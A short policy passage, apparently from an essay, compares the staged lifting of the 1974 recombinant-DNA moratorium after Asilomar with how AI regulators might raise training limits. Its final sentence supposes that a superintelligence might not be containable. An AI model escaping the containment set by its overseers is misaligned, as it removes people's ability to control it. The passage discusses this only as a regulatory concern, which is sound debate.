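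Biologists have ended a moratorium in stages. In 1974 they paused some experiments that combined DNA from different species, and the following year a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous. American officials later relaxed their version of the rules as many of the experiments proved safer than feared. AI regulators could raise a training limit in the same way, but they might not be able to contain a superintelligence as biologists contain bacteria, so they would have to approve the last increase on evidence from weaker systems.
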